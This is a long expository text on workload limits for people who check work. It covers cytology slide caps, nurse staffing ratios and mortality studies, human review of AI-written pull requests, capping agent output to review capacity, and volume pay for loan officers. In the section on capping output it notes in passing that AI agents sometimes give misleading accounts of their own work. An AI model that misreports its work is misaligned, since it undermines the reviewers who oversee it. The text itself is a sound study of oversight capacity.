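For a Pap smear, a doctor or nurse takes cells from a patient's cervix, and a cytotechnologist searches tens of thousands of them for the few that are cancerous or might become so. If she finds any, the slide goes to a pathologist; otherwise, the laboratory usually reports a normal result without anyone checking the slide again. Because a normal result is the default, a cytotechnologist who hurries will produce more normal results, just as a hurried patent examiner grants more patents.

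In November 1987 Walt Bogdanich of the Wall Street Journal reported that laboratories were missing many cervical cancers. Some let their screeners read up to four times as many slides a year as experts recommended, and many paid screeners by the slide. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize. In 1995 a Wisconsin laboratory, Chem-Bio, pleaded no contest to charges of reckless homicide over the deaths of two women whose smears it had misread.

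Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which required the health department to limit how many slides one person could screen. The resulting rule allows at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over no less than eight hours of work. That is an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit covers a person's combined work at all laboratories, so a screener can't read 100 slides at one job and 50 more at another that evening.

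A cap can easily turn into a quota, because a laboratory allowed to give each screener up to 100 slides has a reason to expect 100 from all of them. To prevent this, the rule states that the figure is an absolute maximum and that laboratories must not use it as a performance target.

Most screeners should have a limit below the ceiling of 100 slides in an eight-hour day. Each laboratory's technical supervisor, normally a pathologist, must set a personal maximum for every screener based on accuracy, and reconsider it at least every six months. The supervisor judges accuracy by comparing the screener's readings with his or her own and by using the results of re-screening a sample of the smears the screener passed as normal. For someone who screens for only part of the day, the ceiling is the number of hours × 100 ÷ 8, so five hours at the microscope allow 62 slides.

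The cytology cap ties each screener's workload to her measured accuracy, whereas the patent office assumes that a promotion makes an examiner faster. The cap also stops an employer from responding to a rush by assigning screeners more slides than they are allowed to read, which a ban on quotas does not.

It is hard to say how many more cancers screeners have caught because of the cap, since the same law introduced re-screening and tests of screeners' skill, and deaths from cervical cancer had already been falling for decades. A change in technology produced better evidence on whether 100 slides a day is safe. Newer imaging systems scan each slide and direct the screener to the places most likely to contain abnormal cells. A screener who sees nothing wrong there can pass the slide without examining the rest. Regulators let laboratories count such a slide as half a slide, which raised the possible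 maximum to 200 a day.

In 2010, Elsheikh and colleagues tested heavier loads on one of these systems with a small number of screeners, and found that accuracy fell significantly when they read more than 100 slides a day. The system reduced how much of each slide they had to look at, but the rest still needed as much attention as before. In 2013, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that screeners doing this kind of work average no more than 70 slides a day and screen for no more than seven hours.

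## Staffing ratios and the evidence from mandated nurse numbers

The cytology rule limits how many slides one screener may read in a day. A staffing ratio instead requires the employer to provide a minimum number of staff for a given number of patients, cases or items. Several governments have set such ratios for hospital nurses. California, for example, requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards. Researchers have studied the effects of these ratios for more than 20 years.

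A ratio can be strict or loose depending on how the law applies it. California's ratio applies to each nurse at all times, including nights and meal breaks, so a nurse can't take on a colleague's five patients during lunch. Aiken (2025) explains in *Safe Staffing* that Australian states let hospitals average the ratio across a ward. If the ratio is one to four, five nurses can share 20 patients, and one may have six if the others have fewer. Averaging lets a ward give its sickest patients more attention, but it can leave one nurse overloaded.

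### Plans, committees and sicker patients

A staffing plan states how many staff a hospital will assign to each unit. In some US states, a staffing committee decides the plan's contents, and ward nurses usually hold at least half the seats. A law that requires a plan or a committee doesn't set the number of nurses. Washington State requires hospitals to meet the ratios they set themselves at least 80% of the time, according to *Nurse staffing ratios win over West Coast* in Becker's Hospital Review. Linda Aiken, a nursing researcher who supports legal ratios, writes in *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy* that committees alone don't seem to improve staffing. Her article was published by AFT, a union that represents nurses.

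Ratios also need some adjustment for acuity, meaning how ill the patients are and how much care they need. A ratio fixes the number of nurses before anyone knows what the patients will require, whereas the formula for reviewers derives their number from the time a check takes. California therefore treats its ratios as minimums, and hospitals must score their patients' needs and add nurses when the scores are high enough to require it. In Oregon, the ratio depends on how a doctor or similar practitioner has classified the patient, even if the patient is on a different kind of unit.

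### The laws and their enforcement

California passed its nurse staffing law in 1999, and the ratios took effect in January 2004. A nurse on a medical or surgical ward could have at most six patients at first, and five later. The limit in intensive care is two. Up to half of the nurses a hospital counts toward the ratio may be licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses. The state gave hospitals no extra money, and at first it couldn't fine those that broke the rule, only require a plan to correct the violation.

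In July 2016, Queensland introduced nurse-to-patient ratios of one to four during the day and evening, and one to seven at night, in 27 public hospitals.

Oregon's governor signed a ratio law in August 2023. It allowed five patients per nurse on medical and surgical wards from June 2024 and lowered the limit to four on June 1, 2026. A bill to keep the limit at five died in committee in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026). In *Testimony of Christy Simila* (2026), a nurse who opposed the bill for the Oregon Nurses Association told legislators that hospitals had agreed to the timetable in 2023.

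Oregon has been able to fine hospitals for violating its staffing law since June 2025. Staff filed 1,384 complaints that month and 1,618 the next, compared with 760 and 471 in the same months of 2024, according to the Oregon Health Authority. Some of the rise may come from staff who now expect a complaint to have consequences. By August 2026, Oregon Health & Science University had accumulated more than $1.5 million in fines, the most of any hospital, and more notices were pending. A spokesperson cited the complexity of the requirements (Willamette Week's *OHSU Fined Over $1.5 Million for Oregon Staffing Law Violations* (2026)).

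The US government tried to set national minimum staffing levels for nursing homes in 2024, including a registered nurse on site around the clock. Republican-led states and industry groups sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck down the round-the-clock requirement. Congress then barred the health department from enforcing parts of the rule until September 30, 2034, and the department repealed those parts in December 2025 (CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards* (2025)). The older requirement of a registered nurse for eight hours a day remains (Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS scraps 24-hour RN rule for nursing facilities*).

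### Are more nurses associated with fewer deaths?

In 2002, Aiken and colleagues compared 168 Pennsylvania hospitals covering 232,342 surgical patients. For each additional patient per nurse, the risk of death within 30 days was 7% higher, as was the rate of "failure to rescue", the share of patients with a complication who die. That same year, Needleman and colleagues found fewer failures to rescue in better-staffed hospitals, using records from 799 hospitals in 11 states. In *Nurse Staffing Ratios and Patient Outcomes in Pennsylvania*, Muir (2026) found 8% higher odds of death for each additional patient per nurse across 132 Pennsylvania hospitals and 547,689 patients.

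These studies compare different hospitals at one point in time, which can bias the results in either direction. Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* that a hospital with plenty of nurses may also have better equipment, training and management, so a simple comparison would overstate the nurses' effect. But hospitals also assign more nurses to their sickest patients, which makes good staffing look less effective than it is.

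Some results are so large that they call for caution. In eight Catalan hospitals, patients whose wards supplied more than 90% of the nursing hours they needed had a 59% lower risk of death than other patients (*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*). Nursing hours alone are unlikely to cut deaths by more than half, so this figure probably also reflects other differences between the patients or the wards.

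A better method is to compare each ward with itself, because its equipment and management then can't explain a difference in deaths unless they also changed from day to day. In *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025) linked daily rosters to the records of 626,313 patients on 185 wards in four English hospital groups. They counted a day as understaffed if the ward had fewer registered-nurse hours per patient than its own average. Each understaffed day during a patient's first five days in hospital was associated with an 8% higher risk of death, after adjustment for age, diagnosis and other illnesses.

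In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) studied 77,289 admissions to 82 wards in nine Japanese hospitals. They counted a patient as understaffed if nursing hours per day over the stay averaged less than the ward's median for the year. They then paired each understaffed patient with a similar one who had adequate staffing, which gave 28,846 pairs. In the understaffed group 3.1% died, compared with 2.8% in the other group, a difference of 98 deaths, or about 13% higher odds of death. In a separate regression, the odds were 22% higher.

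Understaffing was associated with deaths only on the day shift. The study may have found no link in the evening or at night because nine hospitals were too few to detect one, or because night staffing affects outcomes it didn't measure. Comparing staffing with each ward's own median is also a weakness, because a ward that is always short of nurses counts as adequately staffed about half the time.

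Neither study rules out the possibility that sicker patients cause the shortage. A rush of emergencies lowers the nursing hours per patient and brings in people who are more likely to die. Before Morioka and colleagues matched their patients, 19.9% of the understaffed group had arrived by ambulance, compared with 15.8% of the others. Matching corrected for this and many other recorded differences, but it can't correct for unrecorded ones.

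There is also a plausible way for low staffing to cause harm, since nurses with too many patients skip some observations and treatments. Several studies have found that this missed care accounts for part of the link between staffing and harm. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020), in *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, admit that observational studies can't prove that low staffing causes harm, but they think it very likely harms some patients. That seems right, though it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

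### Did California's minimum save lives?

A law requiring more nurses may not save lives, even if having more nurses does, because hospitals might ignore it, hire less qualified people or cut other staff to pay for the nurses. To measure a mandate's effect, researchers have to compare what happened after it took effect with what would have happened without it. This comparison matters because staffing was rising across the US. Registered nurses' hours per patient on general hospital wards there grew by 22.9% between 2004 and 2011, according to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*.

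Cook and colleagues used the fact that some Californian hospitals already met the standard before it became law. If the mandate saved lives, the hospitals that had to hire nurses should have improved more than the rest. They sorted 294 hospitals by their average number of patients per nurse in 2000–2002 and compared those years with 2005–2006:

| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Change in patients per nurse | Change in failure to rescue |
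|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 to 4.71 | 17.7% to 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 to 4.27 | 17.1% to 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 to 3.90 | 16.8% to 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 to 3.45 | 16.0% to 12.7% |

The law cut the load in the worst-staffed hospitals from seven patients per nurse to fewer than five. But failure to rescue fell less in those hospitals (2.2 percentage points) than in the best-staffed group (3.3 points), where staffing had hardly changed. A fuller analysis, which used each hospital's distance from the legal standard to predict its change in staffing, also found no significant effect. The estimate was imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible. Cook and colleagues suggest that extra nurses may help only when combined with other things that good hospitals do.

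Mark and colleagues' *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* (2013) compared the state's hospitals with those in 12 states that had no such law. Failure to rescue fell faster in some Californian hospitals than in similar hospitals in the other states, which supports the mandate. But infections caused by medical care rose faster in some Californian hospitals, and rates of respiratory failure and postoperative sepsis did not differ significantly. The rise in infections might mean worse care, but nurses with more time may also find and record more infections.

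Studies of falls and pressure ulcers (bedsores) on Californian wards have mostly found no improvement. Aiken attributes such results to poor measurement and weak study designs, and there is good reason to agree in the case of pressure ulcers. Cook and colleagues found that hospitals with more patients per nurse reported more ulcers before the law, but fewer by 2005–2006. This is probably because staff in well-run hospitals had become more careful about recording them. Earlier research had also found that 89% of Californian patients with pressure ulcers in 2003 already had them on arrival, and Cook and colleagues abandoned the measure.

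By January 2026, 14 reviews had covered 36 studies of ratio laws and similar policies. Most studies found no statistically significant improvement in patient outcomes, and some found fewer failures to rescue and fewer infections only in hospitals that had started with low staffing. Many of the Californian studies used 2003 as their baseline, but hospitals had already begun hiring for the coming law by then, so these studies would tend to underestimate its effect. The evidence is more consistent for the nurses, who had lighter workloads, less burnout and fewer injuries.

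### Queensland and its comparison hospitals

Queensland paid for an independent evaluation before its ratios took effect. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, compared the 27 hospitals under the law with 28 that treated similar patients but were exempt. The researchers used records of 231,902 patients from 2016 and 257,253 from 2018, and measured staffing by surveying nurses.

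The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the exempt hospitals, though that rise could be due to chance. Readmissions rose only in the exempt hospitals, and hospital stays shortened more where the ratios applied.

This is the best evidence that a legal minimum can save lives, but the government chose the hospitals, so something else may have improved in them at the same time. McHugh and colleagues estimate that reducing a nurse's workload by one patient lowers the odds of death by 7%. Workloads fell by nearly one patient on average, which would explain only part of the 11% fall, and other improvements may account for the rest. Surveys are also a rough way to measure staffing, and only 36 of the hospitals had reliable figures.

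Queensland may have done better partly because it had so much room to improve. Some of its nurses had ten patients each before the law. In Massachusetts, which set a minimum only for intensive care, researchers compared six teaching hospitals with 114 in other states and found no change in staffing or patient outcomes. Aiken argues that nobody should have expected a change, because intensive care units, especially in teaching hospitals, already had enough nurses. But room for improvement can't be the whole explanation, since California's worst-staffed hospitals had just as much.

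Small increases in staffing may also make little difference. California raised its minimum for nursing homes in 2018, and total nursing hours rose by 4.8% compared with neighbouring states. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, found improvements in three of 13 quality measures, two of them significant only at the looser 10% level. At that level, chance alone would produce about one significant result among 13 measures.

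### Where projections of lives saved come from

Campaigns for new ratio laws often rely on projections of how many deaths the laws would prevent. Aiken reports estimates that limiting nurses to four patients each would have avoided 4,370 deaths among older New Yorkers over two years, and would avoid 1,155 deaths a year in Pennsylvania. Neither state had such a law, so these effects were not observed.

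To estimate how many lives extra nurses would save, researchers compare death rates in well-staffed and badly staffed hospitals and assume that a hospital which hires more nurses will move from one rate to the other. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deaths a year and six patients per nurse, and the odds of death rise by 8% with each extra patient per nurse. Going down to four patients would cut deaths to about 857 (1,000 ÷ 1.08²), saving 143 lives. But if half of the 8% is due to better equipment and management, the change would save about 75 (1,000 − 1,000 ÷ 1.04²). Researchers also assume that the hospital can find equally good nurses and doesn't cut anything else to pay for them.

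Queensland's widely quoted figure of 145 deaths avoided is also an estimate, because it depends on what would have happened without the law. But it is based on an actual change in hospitals after a mandate, which makes it much better evidence.

### Cost, compliance and who counts as a nurse

In Queensland the extra nurses cost about AU$33 million, while shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about AU$69 million. Saville and colleagues estimate that ending understaffing in their English hospitals would cost £2,778 for each year of healthy life gained, well below their £10,000 threshold for good value. If shorter stays free up money, the hospitals would save more than they spend. The English estimates assume that understaffing causes the whole difference in outcomes. In an earlier review of 23 economic studies, most found that more nurses brought better outcomes at a higher cost, and all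 had a moderate or high risk of bias.

Many employers don't meet legal staffing minimums. A year after California raised its nursing-home standard, 90% of homes met the requirement for total staff, but only about 70% met the one for nurse aides. In South Korea, 63% of larger hospitals complied with the national nursing standard in 2013 (*Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*).

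An employer can also meet a required ratio with cheaper staff. *Safe Staffing* (Dall'ora and Griffiths, 2025), a review funded by the Royal College of Nursing, cites evidence that the Californian hospitals with the largest shortfalls relied more on vocational nurses to fill them. Across the state, though, registered nurses' share of the work didn't fall. Nursing unions also worried that hospitals would lay off aides and give their tasks to nurses, who might then have fewer patients but no more time for each.

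In the English data, filling staffing gaps with permanent staff reduced the risk of death by 7.7%, compared with 4.1% for temporary staff. This may be because permanent staff know the ward, its patients and its routines better, but the figures don't show the cause.

### The case for flexible staffing

Hospitals object that a fixed ratio is too crude. Five patients recovering from routine surgery need less care than three who are getting worse, and the ward manager can see which patients the ward has. A hospital that can't find enough nurses may have to close beds to comply. In Ohio, where nurses are campaigning for a ratio law, hospitals and rural providers say it could make matters worse (Crawford, 2026, *Ohio nurses are overwhelmed. Could a mandatory staffing ratio help?*). Oregon partly addresses this objection by letting rural hospitals seek a two-year exemption, which the staffing committee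 must approve.

Dall'ora and Griffiths reply that flexibility and a minimum work together. California already required hospitals to score their patients' needs before it passed the ratio law, but legislators didn't think this was enough protection. Reviews have found no evidence that the scoring tools improve care except where they lead to more staff overall. Moving nurses to the neediest ward also works badly if every ward is short of nurses. In Saville and colleagues' model, staffing all wards properly was better value than targeting particular groups of patients.

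Aiken reports no evidence that California's ratios caused hospitals to close or cut services. That finding doesn't address the concern that some rural areas have few nurses to hire. This concern is a fair argument for phasing in a ratio, but a weaker one against having any minimum, because a manager with full discretion and a tight budget can always decide that today's patients need fewer nurses.

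### What carries over to approval roles

Nurses mainly monitor patients and deliver care, and seldom approve or reject anything, so the research applies to checkpoints only indirectly. The closest parallel is in monitoring, because a patient who is getting worse goes untreated unless somebody notices, just as a bad item passes a checkpoint unless the reviewer finds a reason to stop it. Given the research on missed care and failure to rescue, reviewers with too many items will probably overlook problems too.

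Employers can't use the evidence on nursing ratios, such as one nurse to five patients, to work out how many benefit claims or AI outputs are too many for one reviewer. The 7% and 8% figures are for deaths, which depend on treatment as well as on noticing problems, and much of a nurse's day goes on physical care, which has no equivalent in checking a document.

The nursing laws are more useful as a guide to drafting a rule. An employer that sets a ratio for reviewers has to decide whether it applies at every moment or on average, who covers breaks, which staff count towards it and how many to add when cases are hard. It also has to give reviewers a way to object when it breaks the ratio, like the protected right some nurses have to contest an unsafe assignment. California's worst-staffed hospitals met the new standard, but their deaths after complications didn't fall any faster, so an inspector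 who only counts reviewers can't assume that the reviewers are catching more problems.

A ratio also depends on each patient or case bringing a fairly steady amount of work. Five hospital beds hold at most five patients, but a program that drafts decisions can double its output overnight while the number of programs per reviewer stays the same.

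## Review capacity when AI agents produce the work

Suppose the program in the benefits office doubles its output from 1,200 drafts a day to 2,400. If a draft still takes 14.8 minutes to review on average, the staffing formula gives 117 reviewers instead of 59. The office can run the program longer at little cost, but it would have to find and train 58 more reviewers.

If the office keeps its 59 reviewers, they have about 7.5 minutes per draft at 85% load, and just under nine if they fill every minute. If one draft in ten is still wrong, refusing all 240 a day at 40 minutes each would use up more than half of the reviewers' time and leave less than four minutes for each of the other drafts, which need 12. The reviewers would probably miss many of the 240. If they insisted on full checks, they would finish about 1,220 drafts a day, and the backlog would grow by nearly 1,200.

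Software companies are already in a similar position. A programmer proposes a change to the shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. AI agents now write many of these changes. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 pull requests merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked AI models to estimate how long an engineer would need to do the same work without help. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours by these estimates.

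### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

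| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had no more time to write comments, so they approved the additional pull requests without comment or didn't review them at all. As the total volume tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

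Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and the AI reviewers may already have raised the smaller points. But waiting times suggest that careful review was scarce. Among changes that got a commented human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes were merged without a commented human review.

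The thinner review did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these measures miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain, so He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop.

### Waiting times and unreviewed changes elsewhere

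Two companies that sell tools for managing software teams have published data from their customers. Both companies have an interest in finding problems, but their samples are very large.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 Faros AI study in which teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median wait for a first review rose by 157%, and teams merged 31% more pull requests without any review, human or automated. Comments per pull request rose by 25%, but this count includes comments by AI reviewers, so it doesn't show that people were reviewing more deeply. Incidents per pull request more than tripled, a much worse result than the flat revert rate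 He and colleagues found. The comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at those companies.

LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests and gives figures at the 75th percentile, meaning that three-quarters of cases fall at or below them. Pull requests created by agents waited 17.6 hours for a reviewer, compared with 3.4 hours for those written without AI. Changes that developers wrote with AI help were much longer than unassisted ones (408 lines against 157), yet reviewers finished them sooner after starting (194 minutes against 252). These figures measure elapsed time, not how long reviewers spent examining the code, but LinearB suggests that reviewers may be scanning for high-level problems instead of evaluating the whole change.

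Results from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, are less consistent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found less discussion of agents' work than of human work. It also found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of 14% by early 2026.

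Whether that is a recovery in oversight depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had told the agent to make it, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' work gets less independent review than people's work if that developer counts as the author, and more if she counts as a reviewer. Counting her as the author is better for judging review as a checkpoint, because she wants the change approved.

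Reviewers can also cover more changes while examining each one less closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

Reviewers report more pressure and less thorough reviews. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% and decreased for 13%, and 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they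 did so less often. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to respond.

In interviews, one developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week. That quota applies to authors, but reviewers have to absorb the work it creates.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

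Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026 (Roytburg (2026), *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out for six hours. On March 10, the Financial Times reported on a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" (Ars Technica (2026), *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*). According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes (Financial Times, quoted in Orosz (2026), *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*).

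Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved AI, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. Both accounts could be true if the two-review rule applied whether or not an engineer had used AI.

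Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* pointed out that a sign-off rule would add to the work of a much smaller workforce. These totals don't show how many potential reviewers had left, since Roytburg reports that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers.

Whatever Amazon decided, the reported rule would have needed enough senior engineers to do the reviews. For example, if 20 junior and mid-level engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a week, and a proper review takes 30 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a week. Four senior engineers would each spend 12.5 hours on them. If one were laid off, the other three would each spend nearly 17 hours, and if AI then doubled the number of changes, they would each spend about 33. That would leave them almost no time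 for their own work, and hiring more junior engineers would only add more changes to review. Managers who introduce a sign-off rule should therefore state who will do the reviews and which of the reviewers' other tasks will stop.

### Hiring, sorting, screening and sampling

The benefits office could hire the 58 extra reviewers, but the program might double its output again before they finished training. The company in He and colleagues' study increased its number of reviewers by half and still fell behind. Faros AI argues that adding reviewers treats a symptom and that companies should improve the code before it reaches review. Better drafts would help, but until drafts improve, reviewers still have to catch the bad ones.

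The office could instead sort drafts by risk and have people review only the riskier half. That leaves 1,200 drafts a day, but if these harder drafts take an average of 20 minutes each, the office needs 79 reviewers rather than 59. Sorting also moves part of the decision to an earlier step, so a dangerous draft that the office labels as routine never reaches a person. One engineer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but broke the usual way of viewing mail, which the team noticed only after merging it.

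Software could screen the routine drafts, as AI reviewers now do at He and colleagues' company, but people must then either spend time checking its findings or trust them. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up, although 78% thought it had improved their reviews. This doesn't prove that the tools save no time, because the most overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to adopt them.

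Reviewing a random 10% of drafts would take only 12 people. A sample gives a good estimate of how often the program makes mistakes, but it prevents few of them. If one draft in ten is wrong, reviewers would see about 24 of the 240 bad drafts each day, and the other 216 would take effect. Sampling is therefore suitable only where the office can find and reverse a wrong decision before it does much harm.

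### Limiting output to review capacity

An organization can also hold the agents' output to what its reviewers can handle. Unlike the cytology cap, this limit applies to the agents and not to each reviewer. It comes from turning the staffing formula around:

maximum items per day = (reviewers × working minutes per reviewer × planned load) ÷ mean minutes per item

Review capacity is 1,219 drafts a day with 59 reviewers, and falls to 1,157 if three of them are ill. The program starts a new draft only when there is room in the queue, so a shortage of reviewers slows production instead of shortening the checks.

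The rule depends on an accurate figure for minutes per item. If managers time reviewers who are already rushing, the mean falls and the formula allows even more drafts. The office should measure the figure when reviewers have enough time and are catching errors.

An agent could stay under a limit on the number of items by producing fewer but larger ones. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research showing that large changes make it harder for reviewers to detect defects, so a software team would also need to limit the size of each change. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 18% of respondents had seen a team block changes that were too large or complex.

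The obvious objection to limiting each reviewer's load is that it gives up much of the gain from automation. If the company in He and colleagues' study had kept the load at its early-2025 level, output would have risen to about 1.5 times the original volume instead of 3.1. The company would have lost about three-quarters of the extra changes, and its revert rate shows no sign that the unreviewed ones did harm. In a benefits office, a limit could also make people wait longer for money they need.

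This objection is persuasive for items that don't need a person's approval. An organization can exempt those openly and take responsibility for letting software decide. He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and setting targets for how much work is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside the targets for output. For everything else, producing more drafts than people can review only lengthens the queue or pushes reviewers to approve work they haven't checked. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* makes the same point using the theory of constraints, a management theory in which speeding up one step doesn't increase a system's output if a later step is the bottleneck.

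The office can also raise the limit by making drafts easier to check. If attaching the relevant evidence to each draft cut an ordinary check from 12 minutes to eight, the mean review time would fall to 11.2 minutes and the same 59 reviewers could handle 1,611 drafts a day. But agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work, so the office would first have to test whether reviewers catch as many errors in eight minutes as in 12.

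## Pay for volume in loan underwriting

If the benefits office paid its reviewers by the draft, they would have a reason to spend only six minutes on each one even if they were given the full 12. Researchers can measure how strong this temptation is by studying banks rather than patent examiners, whose pay scheme stayed the same while their hours changed. Many banks pay the people who approve loans according to how much they lend, and some have changed the scheme while researchers had access to their records.

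### What an underwriter decides

An underwriter decides whether a lender should accept an application and, for many business loans, how much to lend and on what terms. She verifies the applicant's income, debts and assets and looks for signs that he won't repay. Some of her evidence is "hard" information, such as credit scores and tax returns, which anyone at the bank can check later. The rest is "soft" information that the bank mostly has to take her word for, such as her impression in an interview that a shop owner doesn't understand his own accounts.

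A person who both finds borrowers and approves their loans is judging her own sales, so many lenders divide the work. Sales agents collect the documents, and a loan officer who may never meet the applicant makes the decision. The drawback is that the person who met the applicant knows things that aren't in the file. In a model by Heider and Inderst (2012), stronger competition makes finding borrowers more important to a bank. The bank may then lower its standards, ignore soft information and turn its loan officers into salespeople with steep pay for volume.

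### Why paying for quantity reduces care

Economists used to be puzzled that so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains this by looking at jobs with several tasks.

An underwriter has to get through applications and examine them carefully, and more time on one file leaves less for the others. The bank can count her loans every week, but it may need a year or more to learn whether she was careful, and even then a default may be bad luck. If the bank pays her per loan, it raises the reward for quantity but not for care, so she shifts time from care to quantity, and shifts more of it as the payment rises.

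Suppose a bank pays its underwriters $30 for each loan they approve. An underwriter who spends an hour on each file reviews eight a day. If she approves 70% of them, she earns $168. If she spends 40 minutes on each file, she reviews 12 a day, and because she notices fewer problems, she approves 80% and earns $288. On a fixed wage, she would earn the same at either pace.

A fixed wage can therefore be the best choice even when the bank measures output accurately and its staff respond strongly to bonuses. This depends on people doing some careful work without extra pay for it. The same reasoning also supports separating selling from approving, so that the bank can pay salespeople for volume and underwriters a salary.

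### A bank that switched to volume pay

Loan officers in the New England small-business unit of a large US bank earned a fixed salary until 2005. The bank then told about half of them to look for new borrowers as well as screen applications. It cut their salaries by 20% and added a bonus based on the dollars they lent (50%), the number of loans (25%) and how quickly they reached decisions (25%).

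The bank picked the officers by which of two old personnel computer systems held their records. The selection wasn't random, but Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, found no significant differences between the two groups in the year before the change. Their data cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers.

The officers on the new scheme approved a larger share of their applications, though they didn't attract significantly more applications or better ones. The number of loans they made rose by 31% and the average size by 15%. In 17.4% of cases they lent more than the borrower had asked for, compared with about 3.5% for officers on salary. They reached decisions about three days sooner than the usual time of about 40 days. Within a year, 5.2% of their loans were at least 90 days overdue, compared with 4.2% for the officers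 on salary.

By these figures, an officer who had made 100 loans with about four defaults now made 131 with nearly seven. If the first 100 were as safe as before, about 8% of the extra 31 defaulted. This estimate is rough because larger loans also contributed to the rise in defaults.

The higher risk of default wasn't visible in the loan files. Approved applicants had much the same credit scores as before, and the bank charged them similar interest rates. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that the officers had stopped acting on unfavourable soft information. The officers' own risk ratings, which reflected some of that information, no longer had a detectable influence on approvals. A branch manager whose pay depended on how the credit decisions turned out also sat on the committee that approved each loan. This didn't prevent the extra defaults, perhaps because the manager relied on what the loan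 officer chose to report.

The pilot introduced selling duties, pay for volume and pay for speed together, so its results can't show how much harm each one did. At the beginning of 2006 the bank's risk managers reported that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank put everyone back on a fixed salary.

### An experiment with Indian loan officers

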